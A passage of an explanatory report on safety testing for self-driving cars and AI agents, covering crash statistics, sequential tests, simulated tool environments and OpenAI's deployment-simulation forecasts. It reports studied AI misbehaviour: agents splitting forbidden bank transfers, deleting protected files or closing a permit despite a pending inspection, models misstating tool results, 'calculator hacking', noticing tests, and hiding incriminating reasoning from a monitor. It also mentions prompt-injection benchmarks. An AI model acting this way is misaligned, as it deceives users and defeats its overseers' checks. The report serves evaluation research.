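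Some of the checks need more work. In autumn 2026, Britain found that some requirements had no matching assessment and some assessments had no matching requirement. Japan raised a separate problem with *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Investigators may struggle to reproduce such a system's mistakes or find their cause, which makes it harder to show that a repair worked.

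### How Waymo decides, and its record since

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo decides when to deploy its vehicles. For the particular place and conditions of each deployment, the company reviews evidence on the hardware, the driving behaviour and the operation of the service, then judges whether going ahead would create an unreasonable risk. The decision combines many results with engineering judgement, so outsiders can't check it by comparing one number with a threshold.

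The road record is easier to check. At the human benchmark of 0.21 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, Waymo's driverless miles to the end of June 2026 would have included about 57 such crashes. Waymo's rate, rounded to 0.01, corresponds to between two and four. Even if there were four, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be 0.004 to 0.038 per million miles, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

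The interval doesn't account for errors in the benchmark, for example if the human drivers drove on more dangerous roads or at more dangerous times. The distance is also still too short to show much about deaths.

These results are strong evidence for the safety of the service as it has operated so far, but they came too late to inform the decision to start it. They also don't show how accurate Waymo's forecasts were, because a company's vehicles can crash less often than the human benchmark and still crash several times as often as its simulator predicted. Checking the accuracy requires comparing the results with a forecast made in advance.

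### Checking a forecast

Suppose a simulator predicts 2 events per million miles, where an event is a crash above a stated severity. The driverless service then has 5 in its first million. If events occur independently at the predicted rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 5 or more is

$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - e^{-2}\left(1 + 2 + \frac{2^2}{2!} + \frac{2^3}{3!} + \frac{2^4}{4!}\right) \approx 0.053.$$

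A correct forecast would look this bad about once in 19 times. The chance that the forecast is correct also depends on how much the developer trusted the simulator beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 5%. Suppose the developer had put the chance that the true rate was 2 at 80%, and the chance that it was 5 at 20%. Five events are 4.9 times as likely at the higher rate, so the chance that the simulator was too optimistic rises from 20% to about 55%.

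The 95% interval for the true rate runs from 1.6 to 11.7 per million miles. The service might be performing as predicted or almost six times worse, so the developer should neither expand it nor treat the forecast as disproved. It makes sense to freeze the number of cars and the service area while engineers investigate:

- They can compare the miles with the forecast's exposure distribution. If the cars drove far more at night than expected, the simulator may be right about each situation and wrong about how often it occurs.
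- They can recreate each event in the simulator. If it reproduces four but can't reproduce a fifth caused by glare, the forecast left out a type of failure and needs correcting, even if the high count was partly bad luck.
- They can compare near misses with the number predicted, since these are more common. If near misses are also running at more than twice the forecast, bad luck is a much less likely explanation.

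The developer should also decide before launch how many events would trigger each response. The table shows how different limits would perform over the first million miles.

| Limit | Chance of reaching it if the true rate is 2 | Chance if the true rate is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 events | 14% | 57% |
| 5 events | 5.3% | 37% |
| 6 events | 1.7% | 21% |
| 7 events | 0.5% | 11% |

A reasonable rule might be to freeze expansion at 5 events and bring back safety drivers at 7. A serious crash that a careful driver would have avoided should stop the service, whatever the event count.

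If the company chooses the limit after seeing the results, it can defend almost any decision. A manager who wants to expand can point out that 5.3% is above the customary 5% threshold, while a colleague who wants to stop can round it down to 5%. Someone may also argue that one of the five crashes shouldn't count because the other driver was at fault. With four crashes, the chance rises to 14% and the result no longer seems worrying. Excluding the crash for that reason may be fair, but only if the forecast excluded such crashes too.

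No limit works well over such a short distance. A limit of 5 events would miss a doubled rate 63% of the time. Over 5 million miles, a limit of 16 events would have about the same false-alarm rate and detect a doubled rate 84% of the time. But if the rate had doubled, the public would be exposed to about 20 events over that distance instead of 10.

### Looking at the data more than once

Companies watch their crash data continuously, and the table's percentages apply to a single look. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a month, and the developer applies the 5-event limit to each month separately. Even if the forecast is right, the chance of at least one alarm in a year is

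$$1 - (1 - 0.053)^{12} \approx 48\%.$$

Raising the monthly limit to 7 brings this back to about 5%, but slows the detection of a real problem.

Checking the results every month can also make it too easy to advance. If a service drives a million miles a month and averages 2 events per million miles, it has a 13.5% chance of no events in a given month, but an 83% chance of at least one such month in a year. At twice that event rate, the yearly chance is still 20%. If a developer expands the service after the first month without an event, the decision therefore depends mostly on how long the developer was willing to wait.

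A *sequential test* avoids both problems by using the whole record. After $m$ million miles and $x$ events, it compares how likely the record is at 4 events per million with how likely it is at 2:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{4}{2}\right)^{x} e^{-(4-2)m} = 2^x e^{-2m}.$$

The developer sends the system back if $\Lambda$ reaches 20. If the forecast is right, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. Five events in the first million miles give a $\Lambda$ of 4.3, which is a warning but not enough to act on alone. Another five in the second million raise it to 18.8, and an eleventh soon afterwards would push it past 20. If the rate really is 4, $\Lambda$ takes roughly 4 million miles on average to reach the limit. The developer has to choose both rates and the limit in advance.

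### When the software changes

How much of a vehicle's test record still applies after a software update depends on what the update changes. A new map of one street leaves most of the evidence valid. Retraining an end-to-end model could change how the car behaves anywhere, so the developer has less reason to count miles driven before the update.

Even at Waymo's mileage, a single software version can provide little evidence of its safety. Waymo reported nearly 200 million driverless miles in February 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June, or about 15 million a month. If it replaced the software every month and a version had no serious-injury crashes in its 15 million miles, the $3/n$ rule would put that version's crash rate below 0.20 per million miles, just under the human benchmark of 0.21. A version with ten times Waymo's overall rate of serious-injury crashes would still have a 22%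 chance of getting through the month without one.

Developers therefore need evidence of how a new version behaves differently from the old one. They can run both through the same scenarios, including every past crash and near miss, and examine each case where the results differ. They can then release the new version to a small part of the fleet, with its own forecast and limits, while the rest keeps the old one. A bad update then affects fewer cars. If developers assign cars to the two groups at random, both groups should face similar weather and traffic.

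The UN rules handle updates mainly through the safety management system and the duty to keep the safety case valid. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, supports this in its comments on the draft, because a one-time document would go out of date as the software and operating domain changed. A Dutch proposal from October 2026 would go further and regulate AI by auditing how a company trains, tests and monitors its models, without requiring new approval for each model update. This would suit frequent releases, but a well-run process can still produce a bad version, so regulators would rely more on monitoring to detect one.

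Safety monitoring of vehicles already in use is still immature. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* described it as conceptual rather than operational. The European Commission has since tested warning signs on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a random crash was compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision did so about 83% of the time. In real traffic, normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms from either measure would be false. The two measures are better for spotting a change between software versions than for predicting individual crashes.

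### Should a safety case have a pass mark?

The UN regulations require that an automated car not cause a collision and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they set no maximum crash rate. According to an official account in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

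Supporters see this flexibility as a strength. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, whose research group at Warwick contributed to the regulation, calls the safety case and learning from deployment its key features. The same rules can cover a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry, even though they need different evidence. A limit on deaths would also be impossible to verify before release, for the reasons Kalra and Paddock gave. Setting a pass mark on a fixed list of simulated scenarios instead would give manufacturers an incentive to tune their vehicles to that list.

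Consumer Reports objects that a comparison with a hypothetical careful driver means little without objective criteria. The choice of criterion greatly affects how many miles of testing are needed. According to RAND's figures, showing that a vehicle's rate of reported crashes is 20% lower than the average driver's takes about 40 times as many miles as showing, with no reported crashes, that it is no higher. Two manufacturers could therefore claim to meet the same standard with very different amounts of evidence.

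Consumer Reports also warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The risk is greater in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, than in countries where an authority reviews the case before sale. Even in those countries, an assessor without a numerical standard may find it hard to reject a long, well-written argument.

The lack of a universal number is defensible, but each manufacturer should have to commit to its own. Before release, the manufacturer could give the regulator its forecast for each type of event, the distance over which it will check the forecast, and the counts that would freeze or stop the service. The numbers could then differ between vehicles, and outsiders could still see when a forecast had failed. To make that comparison, outsiders would also need the miles driven, which Consumer Reports would require companies to report.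 The European Commission's October 2026 proposals, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would do some of this. They include measurable criteria for reportable events, a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and a requirement to use findings from the road in reviews of a vehicle's approval.

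## Building and ordering test environments for AI agents

An AI agent works mostly with software, such as file stores, mailboxes and databases, and with the people who use it. Testers can simulate these surroundings at several levels of fidelity, much as vehicle developers simulate roads. Suppose a company tells an agent to clean up its cloud storage by deleting files nobody needs. The agent should remove duplicates and abandoned drafts, but it could also delete the only backup of the customer database because nobody has needed to open it for two years.

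The table follows this task through six levels, roughly from cheapest to costliest, with one failure that first becomes visible at each.

| Level | What responds to the agent | A failure that first becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded transcript | Nothing. The model reads the log of an earlier clean-up and proposes the next step | It proposes deleting a folder called "backup" |
| Emulated tools | A second language model, which writes the replies | After listing the files, the agent deletes the backup without opening it or asking anyone |
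| Mock programming interface | A small program that keeps a list of files | The agent deletes the copies of a file, loses track, and deletes the original too |
| Real software in a container | A real storage server on an isolated machine | A deletion command matches more files than the agent intended |
| Copy of a production system | The company's own folders and permissions, duplicated | The agent deletes an "old" folder that the payroll program reads every month |
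| Live system | The storage that staff are using | A colleague saves a file to a folder while the agent is deciding to delete it |

Transcripts have the same weakness as log replay for cars, because the model can propose a bad step but the tester can't see what it would do next. Emulated tools remove this limit, and the tester has to describe the storage system but not build it.

A mock interface is ordinary code that accepts the real service's commands and keeps its own records, so a deleted file stays deleted. Its inaccuracies come from what its programmers left out. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared mocks of 14 tools from Lark, an office-software suite, with 50 recorded uses of the real tools, restoring the original conditions each time. Mocks based only on the documentation gave generic error messages where the real service returns specific codes. This could matter for safety, because an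 agent that gets a vague error may retry with a broader command.

Containers run real software isolated from the outside world. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) uses them for 356 tasks. A copy of the company's production system also includes its real flaws, such as misleading folder names and forgotten permissions. It takes more work to set up, because someone has to remove private data and cut every outside connection so that the agent's test emails don't reach real customers.

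Most published safety tests use the middle levels. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 of them and classed 34 as sandboxes with programmed tools, 4 as containers, 1 as emulated and 1 as live. It had no category for copies of production systems.

### What changes when the model can act

The cheapest test is to ask a model in a chat what it would do. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, compared this with testing models in a mock banking system whose rules forbade transfers above $1,000, including larger sums split into parts. They ran each prompt in text only, with tools that blocked forbidden transfers, and with tools that let them through. Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, never broke the rules in text. With tools, it attempted or made forbidden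 transfers in 63% of plain requests and in 12% to 85% of the others, depending on the wording. In one example, a model refused to send $2,000 when it could only write, but sent two payments of $1,000 when it had tools.

Two older models and one kind of task are limited evidence, but other studies have found the same pattern. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and concluded that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models and found cases in all six where the model refused a request in text while carrying it out through tool calls.

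Chat tests can't replace tests with tools, and they may not even help as a control variate. Llama's text results never varied, so they couldn't correlate with its behaviour when it had tools.

Testers should record attempted forbidden actions as well as damage. On requests that needed some arithmetic first, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the system blocked them, but completed them in 41% when it didn't. In the storage task, testers should log every deletion command, including those that fail.

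### How accurate emulated tools are

Emulated tools entered safety testing in 2023 with ToolEmu, which used the language model GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools. According to Li, Fung and colleagues, testing took about 15 minutes instead of about 8 hours in a real sandbox, and human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged to be realistic. That figure measures false alarms, but it is based on human judgement rather than repeated runs with real tools. It doesn't measure how many failures ToolEmu missed.

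Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured emulation more directly in *EnvSimBench*. They gave seven leading language models the exact state of a software system, a tool's source code and one call to that tool, then asked them to predict the tool's reply and the system's new state. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers for all 400 calls. The models got the whole state right 99% to 100% of the time when a call left it unchanged, but only 10% to 23% of the time when the call changed it, or 19% to 25% with extra reasoning. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

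Exact matching is a harsh test because it penalises errors that rarely matter for safety, such as a timestamp that is off by a minute. In calls that changed three or more things, about a quarter of the failures involved values like this, which no model could predict without running the code. Other errors do matter for safety. The models often left out newly created records, such as log entries, and in one case four of them rejected a valid request over a problem that the code didn't recognise. If an emulated storage service applies a nonexistent rule against deleting backups, the agent's worst mistake produces only a harmless error message.

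These errors are hard to spot from the conversation. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong states in those larger updates came with exactly the right reply. An emulator could report that it had deleted a file and still list the file ten steps later.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, try to prevent this by keeping a separate record of the state, which a program checks after every action. When they replayed the agent's actions in the real environment, more of them remained valid than with a conventional emulator. *From Word to World* (2025) used a similar test. In three structured text-based worlds, 91% to 96% of emulated runs still worked in the real environment, but the share was typically below 80% in an online shop, where search results vary widely. Starting the emulator from real search results raised one agent's share from 56% to nearly 100%.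 For the storage task, the emulator could start from a real list of the company's files.

Both replays check whether a run still works, not whether a safety failure happens again. A realistic appearance is even weaker evidence that a simulator reproduces safety failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a language model comparing real runs with runs from OpenAI's tool simulator picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, but two runs can look equally real and contain different failures.

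### Simulated users are too easy

Many tests also need a user for the agent to talk to, usually simulated by a language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such models with 451 people, all playing customers of the same agent in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It therefore failed about 40% less often with the most lenient simulator than with people.

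The simulated customers tended to give their names and order numbers at once and stay polite, and they rarely pushed back. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote but only 1% of what GPT-4o wrote. In the storage task, a simulated manager might write "delete everything in the archive except the database backups", while a real one would write "just clear out the old stuff". The agent is much more likely to delete the backup after the second instruction.

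Making the simulators behave more like people is difficult. Four models trained to imitate people made the agent fail too often, and Zhou and colleagues think this is because the models had trouble following the role-play instructions. Rewriting another model's prompt to correct the known differences from people lowered its overall similarity to them from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The study measures task completion, not safety, and whether a run counts as a success depends on who judges it. People judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the automatic check to be successful. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases.

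### Do realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour?

Li, Fung and colleagues argue that realistic environments expose more unsafe behavior than simulated ones. Agents in OpenAgentSafety's containers behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks where safety was at stake, compared with a failure rate of 23.9% in ToolEmu. But the two benchmarks use different tasks, agents and scoring, so these rates aren't directly comparable, and the 23.9% is for the safest agent that ToolEmu tested. The same review also contains a counterexample in Agent-SafetyBench, a sandbox with programmed tools, where agents behaved safely only 30.4% of the time on average.

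In the same paper, the team made a closer comparison by running twelve models on two tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. In AgentDojo, which the team classes as containerised, the attacks succeeded 40% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. In InjecAgent, a sandbox, ten of the twelve models resisted all 50 attacks. The models and the type of risk were the same, but the tasks and attacks were not, so AgentDojo's attacks may have been better. The rankings also differed between benchmarks. Grok 4.20 was the safest model in AgentDojo but the worst or second worst in the other three benchmarks the team used, so a tester can't treat one benchmark as a cheap version of another.

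Adding realism to a single test gives cleaner evidence. *ANCHOR* (2026) let an automated auditor surround an agent with convincing project files and company applications. This may also have given the agent fewer signs that it was being tested. The average harm score rose only from 82.1 to 85.9, but a measure of how far the agent went beyond its instructions rose from 29.6 to 55.2.

*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a matched safety comparison. Eight models steered an agent along 36 crowded routes in a simulated city, once with the city paused while the model was thinking and once with it still moving.

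| | City pauses while the model thinks | City keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it with no collision, hazard or traffic violation | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Most of the extra collisions happened while the model was still computing its next move. A different model had the fewest collisions in each setting. The instructions differed slightly, because those for the moving city encouraged shorter moves, and both settings are simulations. Still, the result is relevant to office software, because mock services and containers usually don't change between the agent's commands, while people using a live storage system keep saving files.

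The percentages also put a limit on how useful the frozen city could be as a cheap simulator. Of the 288 pairs of runs, about 57 were fully safe in the frozen city and 2 in the moving one. Even if those 2 were among the 57, the correlation between the verdicts would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.007 \times (1-0.198)}{(1-0.007) \times 0.198}} \approx 0.17.$$

Frozen runs could therefore remove at most about 3% of the variance from an estimate of fully safe runs in the moving city. A continuous score, such as the number of collisions, might correlate better.

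### The missing paired experiment

No published study appears to have run the same safety tasks with the same agent at several levels, from emulated tools to real software, and reported how closely the verdicts correlate. The allocation rule for simulators depends on that correlation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the environments used to train and test agents, also describes the evaluation of fidelity as under-researched.

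If ToolEmu's 15 minutes and the real sandbox's 8 hours were the times for each run, an emulated run would take 1/32 as long as a real one. Under the allocation rule, emulated runs would then be worth using only if their correlation with real ones was above about 0.34. If most of the 8 hours went into building the sandbox, which a team does once, the correlation would have to be higher.

The experiment itself is not complicated:

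1. Write 500 tasks like the storage clean-up, hard enough that about 10% of container runs fail, and give each the same starting files at every level.
2. Run the same version of the agent, with the same instructions, on emulated tools, a mock interface and real software in a container. Repeat a random 50 tasks on a copy of a production system.
3. Apply one definition of failure everywhere, such as any command that would delete a protected file. Judging the commands avoids relying on the emulator's own record of what happened.
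4. Run every task in the container a second time, to see how well the container agrees with itself.

This would produce about 50 failures in the first set of container runs. If the emulated runs caught half of them, the 95% interval for the catch rate would be about 36% to 64%. That is wide, but much better than a guess. RAS-Eval might be a good place to start, since Li, Fung and colleagues report that it supports both simulated and real tools.

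The repeat runs in step 4 matter because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A tester can make a pedestrian step out at the same moment in two driving simulators, but two runs of an agent may diverge after the first sentence. Suppose the agent never fails half of the tasks and fails each of the others 20% of the time, at every level. With $p_i$ as its failure probability on task $i$ and $\bar p$ as the average, the correlation between two single runs of the same task is

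$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)} = \frac{0.01}{0.09} \approx 0.11,$$

even though the cheap environment is a perfect copy of the costly one. Averaging 20 cheap runs of each task raises the correlation to about 0.28. A low correlation between single runs is therefore not proof of a bad emulator, and comparing it with the container's agreement with itself shows how much of the problem is chance.

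Like the paired trials of robots, the experiment would give little information about rare failures.

### Moving an agent into real work

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) suggests an order for the levels. Its own tests use simulated tools and 1,072 scenarios in which a second language model pressures the agent to overstep. In one scenario, the second model urges the agent to close a building permit quickly. The agent looks up the records, which show that a fire-safety inspection is still pending, and closes the permit anyway. Across 12 agents, an average of 47.1% of runs were unsafe, though two agents stayed below 10%.

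They propose three further steps:

1. Add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator.
2. Move selected scenarios to sandboxed or staging versions of real applications, with the real programming interfaces.
3. Let the agent do limited, monitored work in real workflows, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences.

This resembles the path from simulator to test track to supervised driving, but Jia and colleagues don't set stage gates, the results an agent must achieve before taking the next step. Their 47.1% can't be used as a forecast because they designed the scenarios to provoke failures. For the storage agent, a gate before step 3 might require the agent to complete 3,000 clean-ups on a copy of production without losing a protected file. The clean-ups would be drawn at random from the kind the company really needs. By the $3/n$ rule, passing would indicate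 a failure probability below one in 1,000.

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions serves the same purpose as putting a safety driver in a self-driving car, and it leaves better evidence. After a safety driver takes over, engineers have to simulate what the car would have done. But if a manager refuses a deletion, the company already has a list of the files the agent proposed to delete, so it can count the losses that only the manager prevented. However, someone who has approved 500 harmless deletions may not read the next request carefully.

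A company can expand the agent's permissions in stages, as well as the environments it works in. The storage agent could at first only list the files it would delete, then move them to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, and delete files permanently only after it has a good record with the bin. Vehicle developers have no equivalent of the bin because they can't undo a crash.

AI developers often give access in a similar order, first to their own employees, then to selected users, and then to everyone. Employees' use can also supply material for tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, for example, describes how OpenAI's researchers simulated tools for tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

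Suppose 1,000 employees each give a new agent 20 tasks a day. After 30 days without a serious failure, the $3/n$ rule puts the failure rate below one in 200,000 tasks. But this bound applies only to tasks like theirs. People who build AI systems probably word their requests more carefully than most customers and notice a bad deletion sooner. Selected users aren't a random sample of the public either, especially if the developer picks experts or companies with strong security.

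Even if the bound carried over, a service that handled a million tasks a day could still have up to five serious failures a day. The developer should therefore add users gradually and set failure limits in advance, as with a driverless service. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can restrict it again within hours, but one that publishes the model for download needs the evidence before release because it can't restrict the model afterward.

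## Forecasting an AI agent's failure rate from past use

*Deployment simulation* is the language-model counterpart of log replay. It estimates how often a new model will misbehave by having it answer messages that real users sent to an earlier model. OpenAI researchers described and tested the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). Most of the tests used ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and a separate study covered coding agents.

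The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to the live service as possible.
3. Search the new replies with an automated auditor for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the language model that grades each kind, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
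5. After release, run the same graders on real replies and compare.

Because the conversations in step 1 are sampled at random, they already follow the exposure distribution, as long as users keep asking for the same things.

Unlike log replay, deployment simulation stops after one reply, so it never has to use a recorded user message as the response to something the new model wrote. But stopping there means it misses failures that build up over several exchanges. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. For a coding agent, a single "reply" can also include hundreds of tool calls.

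### What the team forecast

The team used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking models, which reason in writing before they answer. Of the 20 categories of behaviour, 11 were harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. The sample excluded business customers, API use and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to those uses.

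GPT-5.4 was the main test case. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulator more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April and looked at the outcomes from 21 April. The team therefore made its final forecasts without having seen the outcomes, although the model was already in use. The forecasts for earlier versions were retrospective.

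The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses the previous model's rates as the forecast. The other uses Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test set of conversations in which earlier models misbehaved.

### Direction and rate

Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a category of harmful content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times. Challenging Prompts got 7 right. Three of its six misses were for extremist content, which its prompts never drew out of any of the models, so it couldn't predict a change. Excluding those three cases, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all 4 right. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance.

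Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
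| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating things its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, an agent uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. Chance can't explain the error, because at the real rate the roughly 200,000 replayed conversations would have contained about 70 cases, while the forecast corresponds to about 3.

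OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. A true rate of 10 per 100,000 would then typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7. But simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates to predict GPT-5.4's gives about the same median error, based on the published rates for GPT-5.4.

The registered test of this comparison found no overall gain from the simulation (p = 0.66). The simulation beat the "no change" forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The team points out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which makes "no change" hard to beat. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But the "no change" forecast is, by definition, wrong by at least that factor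 in those 11 categories, and a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

The simulation beat Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team doesn't treat this as confirmation, because it corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Before that correction, the simulation won in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006). A second correction, to a mistyped past rate, raised the p-value in the "no change" comparison from 0.20 to 0.66. Both corrections made the method look worse, and the team reported them in full.

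The nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates. A developer who uses such a forecast to decide whether an agent moves to the next stage should therefore add a safety margin, especially for behaviour that involves tools.

### Behaviour nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team reports that its automated audit would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new, so the team concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times, and the only direct evidence for that assumption is one fairly common behaviour in an earlier model.

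A test of OpenAI's monitor for coding agents gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 describes removing each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to see whether it would still flag that behaviour. The monitor still gave 95% of the severe cases at least the next rating down, but it rated fewer than half of them severe. Human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated severe.

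### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated service differs from the real one, or because users start asking for different things. The team separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after release. Write $r(A \to B)$ for the rate when model $A$ answers conversations recorded with model $B$, and $r(A)$ for model $A$'s real rate. Then

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{change in requests}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment mismatch}}.$$

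Only the conversations differ in the first fraction; the model and the simulator are the same. The second fraction uses the same model and the same kind of conversation, so a difference beyond chance comes from the simulator. The two errors can partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low.

The largest forecasting errors came mainly from differences between the simulator and the real environment. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the simulator must account for a factor of at least 8 in that error.

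The team suspects that the main cause was its software for generating replies, which differed from the live service's until the team fixed it. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search replayed weeks later returns different pages. Such a mismatch can almost eliminate a behaviour that depends on the tool. Users' requests probably changed less, because the models were similar and came out only months apart. If a release let people do something entirely new, changes in requests could matter more than the other causes, and the team warns against assuming that its results would hold in that case.

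Before a release, developers can measure the mismatch between simulated and real rates by replaying the current model on its own traffic, then use the result to correct the forecast for the new model. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 and its real rate was 56.0. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion changes it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. But across the nine categories of harmful content with published figures, this correction lowers the typical error only from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4.

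### Simulating a coding agent's tools

A coding agent reads files, runs programs and calls online services, so replaying its work needs something to answer those calls. Rebuilding every outside system is impractical, and connecting an unreleased model to the live ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The team used emulated tools instead, and gave the tool simulator four aids:

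- **The original run.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it can get the same answer, including any error message.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands on a copy in a container and report what really happens.
- **A database of past calls and replies.** It shows what each tool's answers normally look like.
- **Read-only access to online services.** The simulator can look up real information but can't change anything.

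The team tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A language model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

The aids help least when the new agent does something the old one never tried. If the new agent deletes files in the copied code, the container still shows the true result. But if it deletes a folder in cloud storage, the simulator has to make up the reply because the original run contains no such call.

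OpenAI says that when the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic, the rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of those in real use.

### Whether the model notices the test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*. The team measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. One monitor checked the model's written reasoning for statements that this was a test of its alignment, and another checked it for any thoughts about grading or oversight.

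| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

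The simulation is far closer to real use than any conventional test is. But part of the gap comes from the type of task. The classifier relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions, and most of its false alarms in real traffic came from people trying out the model or doing school assignments. Comparing the coding tests with real coding work would be fairer than comparing them with general chat.

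Newer coding agents seem to recognize more often that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes replaying 54,218 employee tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from a mixture of models, so OpenAI relies more on the realism test, in which simulated runs passed as real 42.6% of the time.

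Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour in those tasks and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The gap remained after OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed awareness of a test. But the monitor depends on the models' written reasoning, and the same report found that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects.

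### Checks since June 2026

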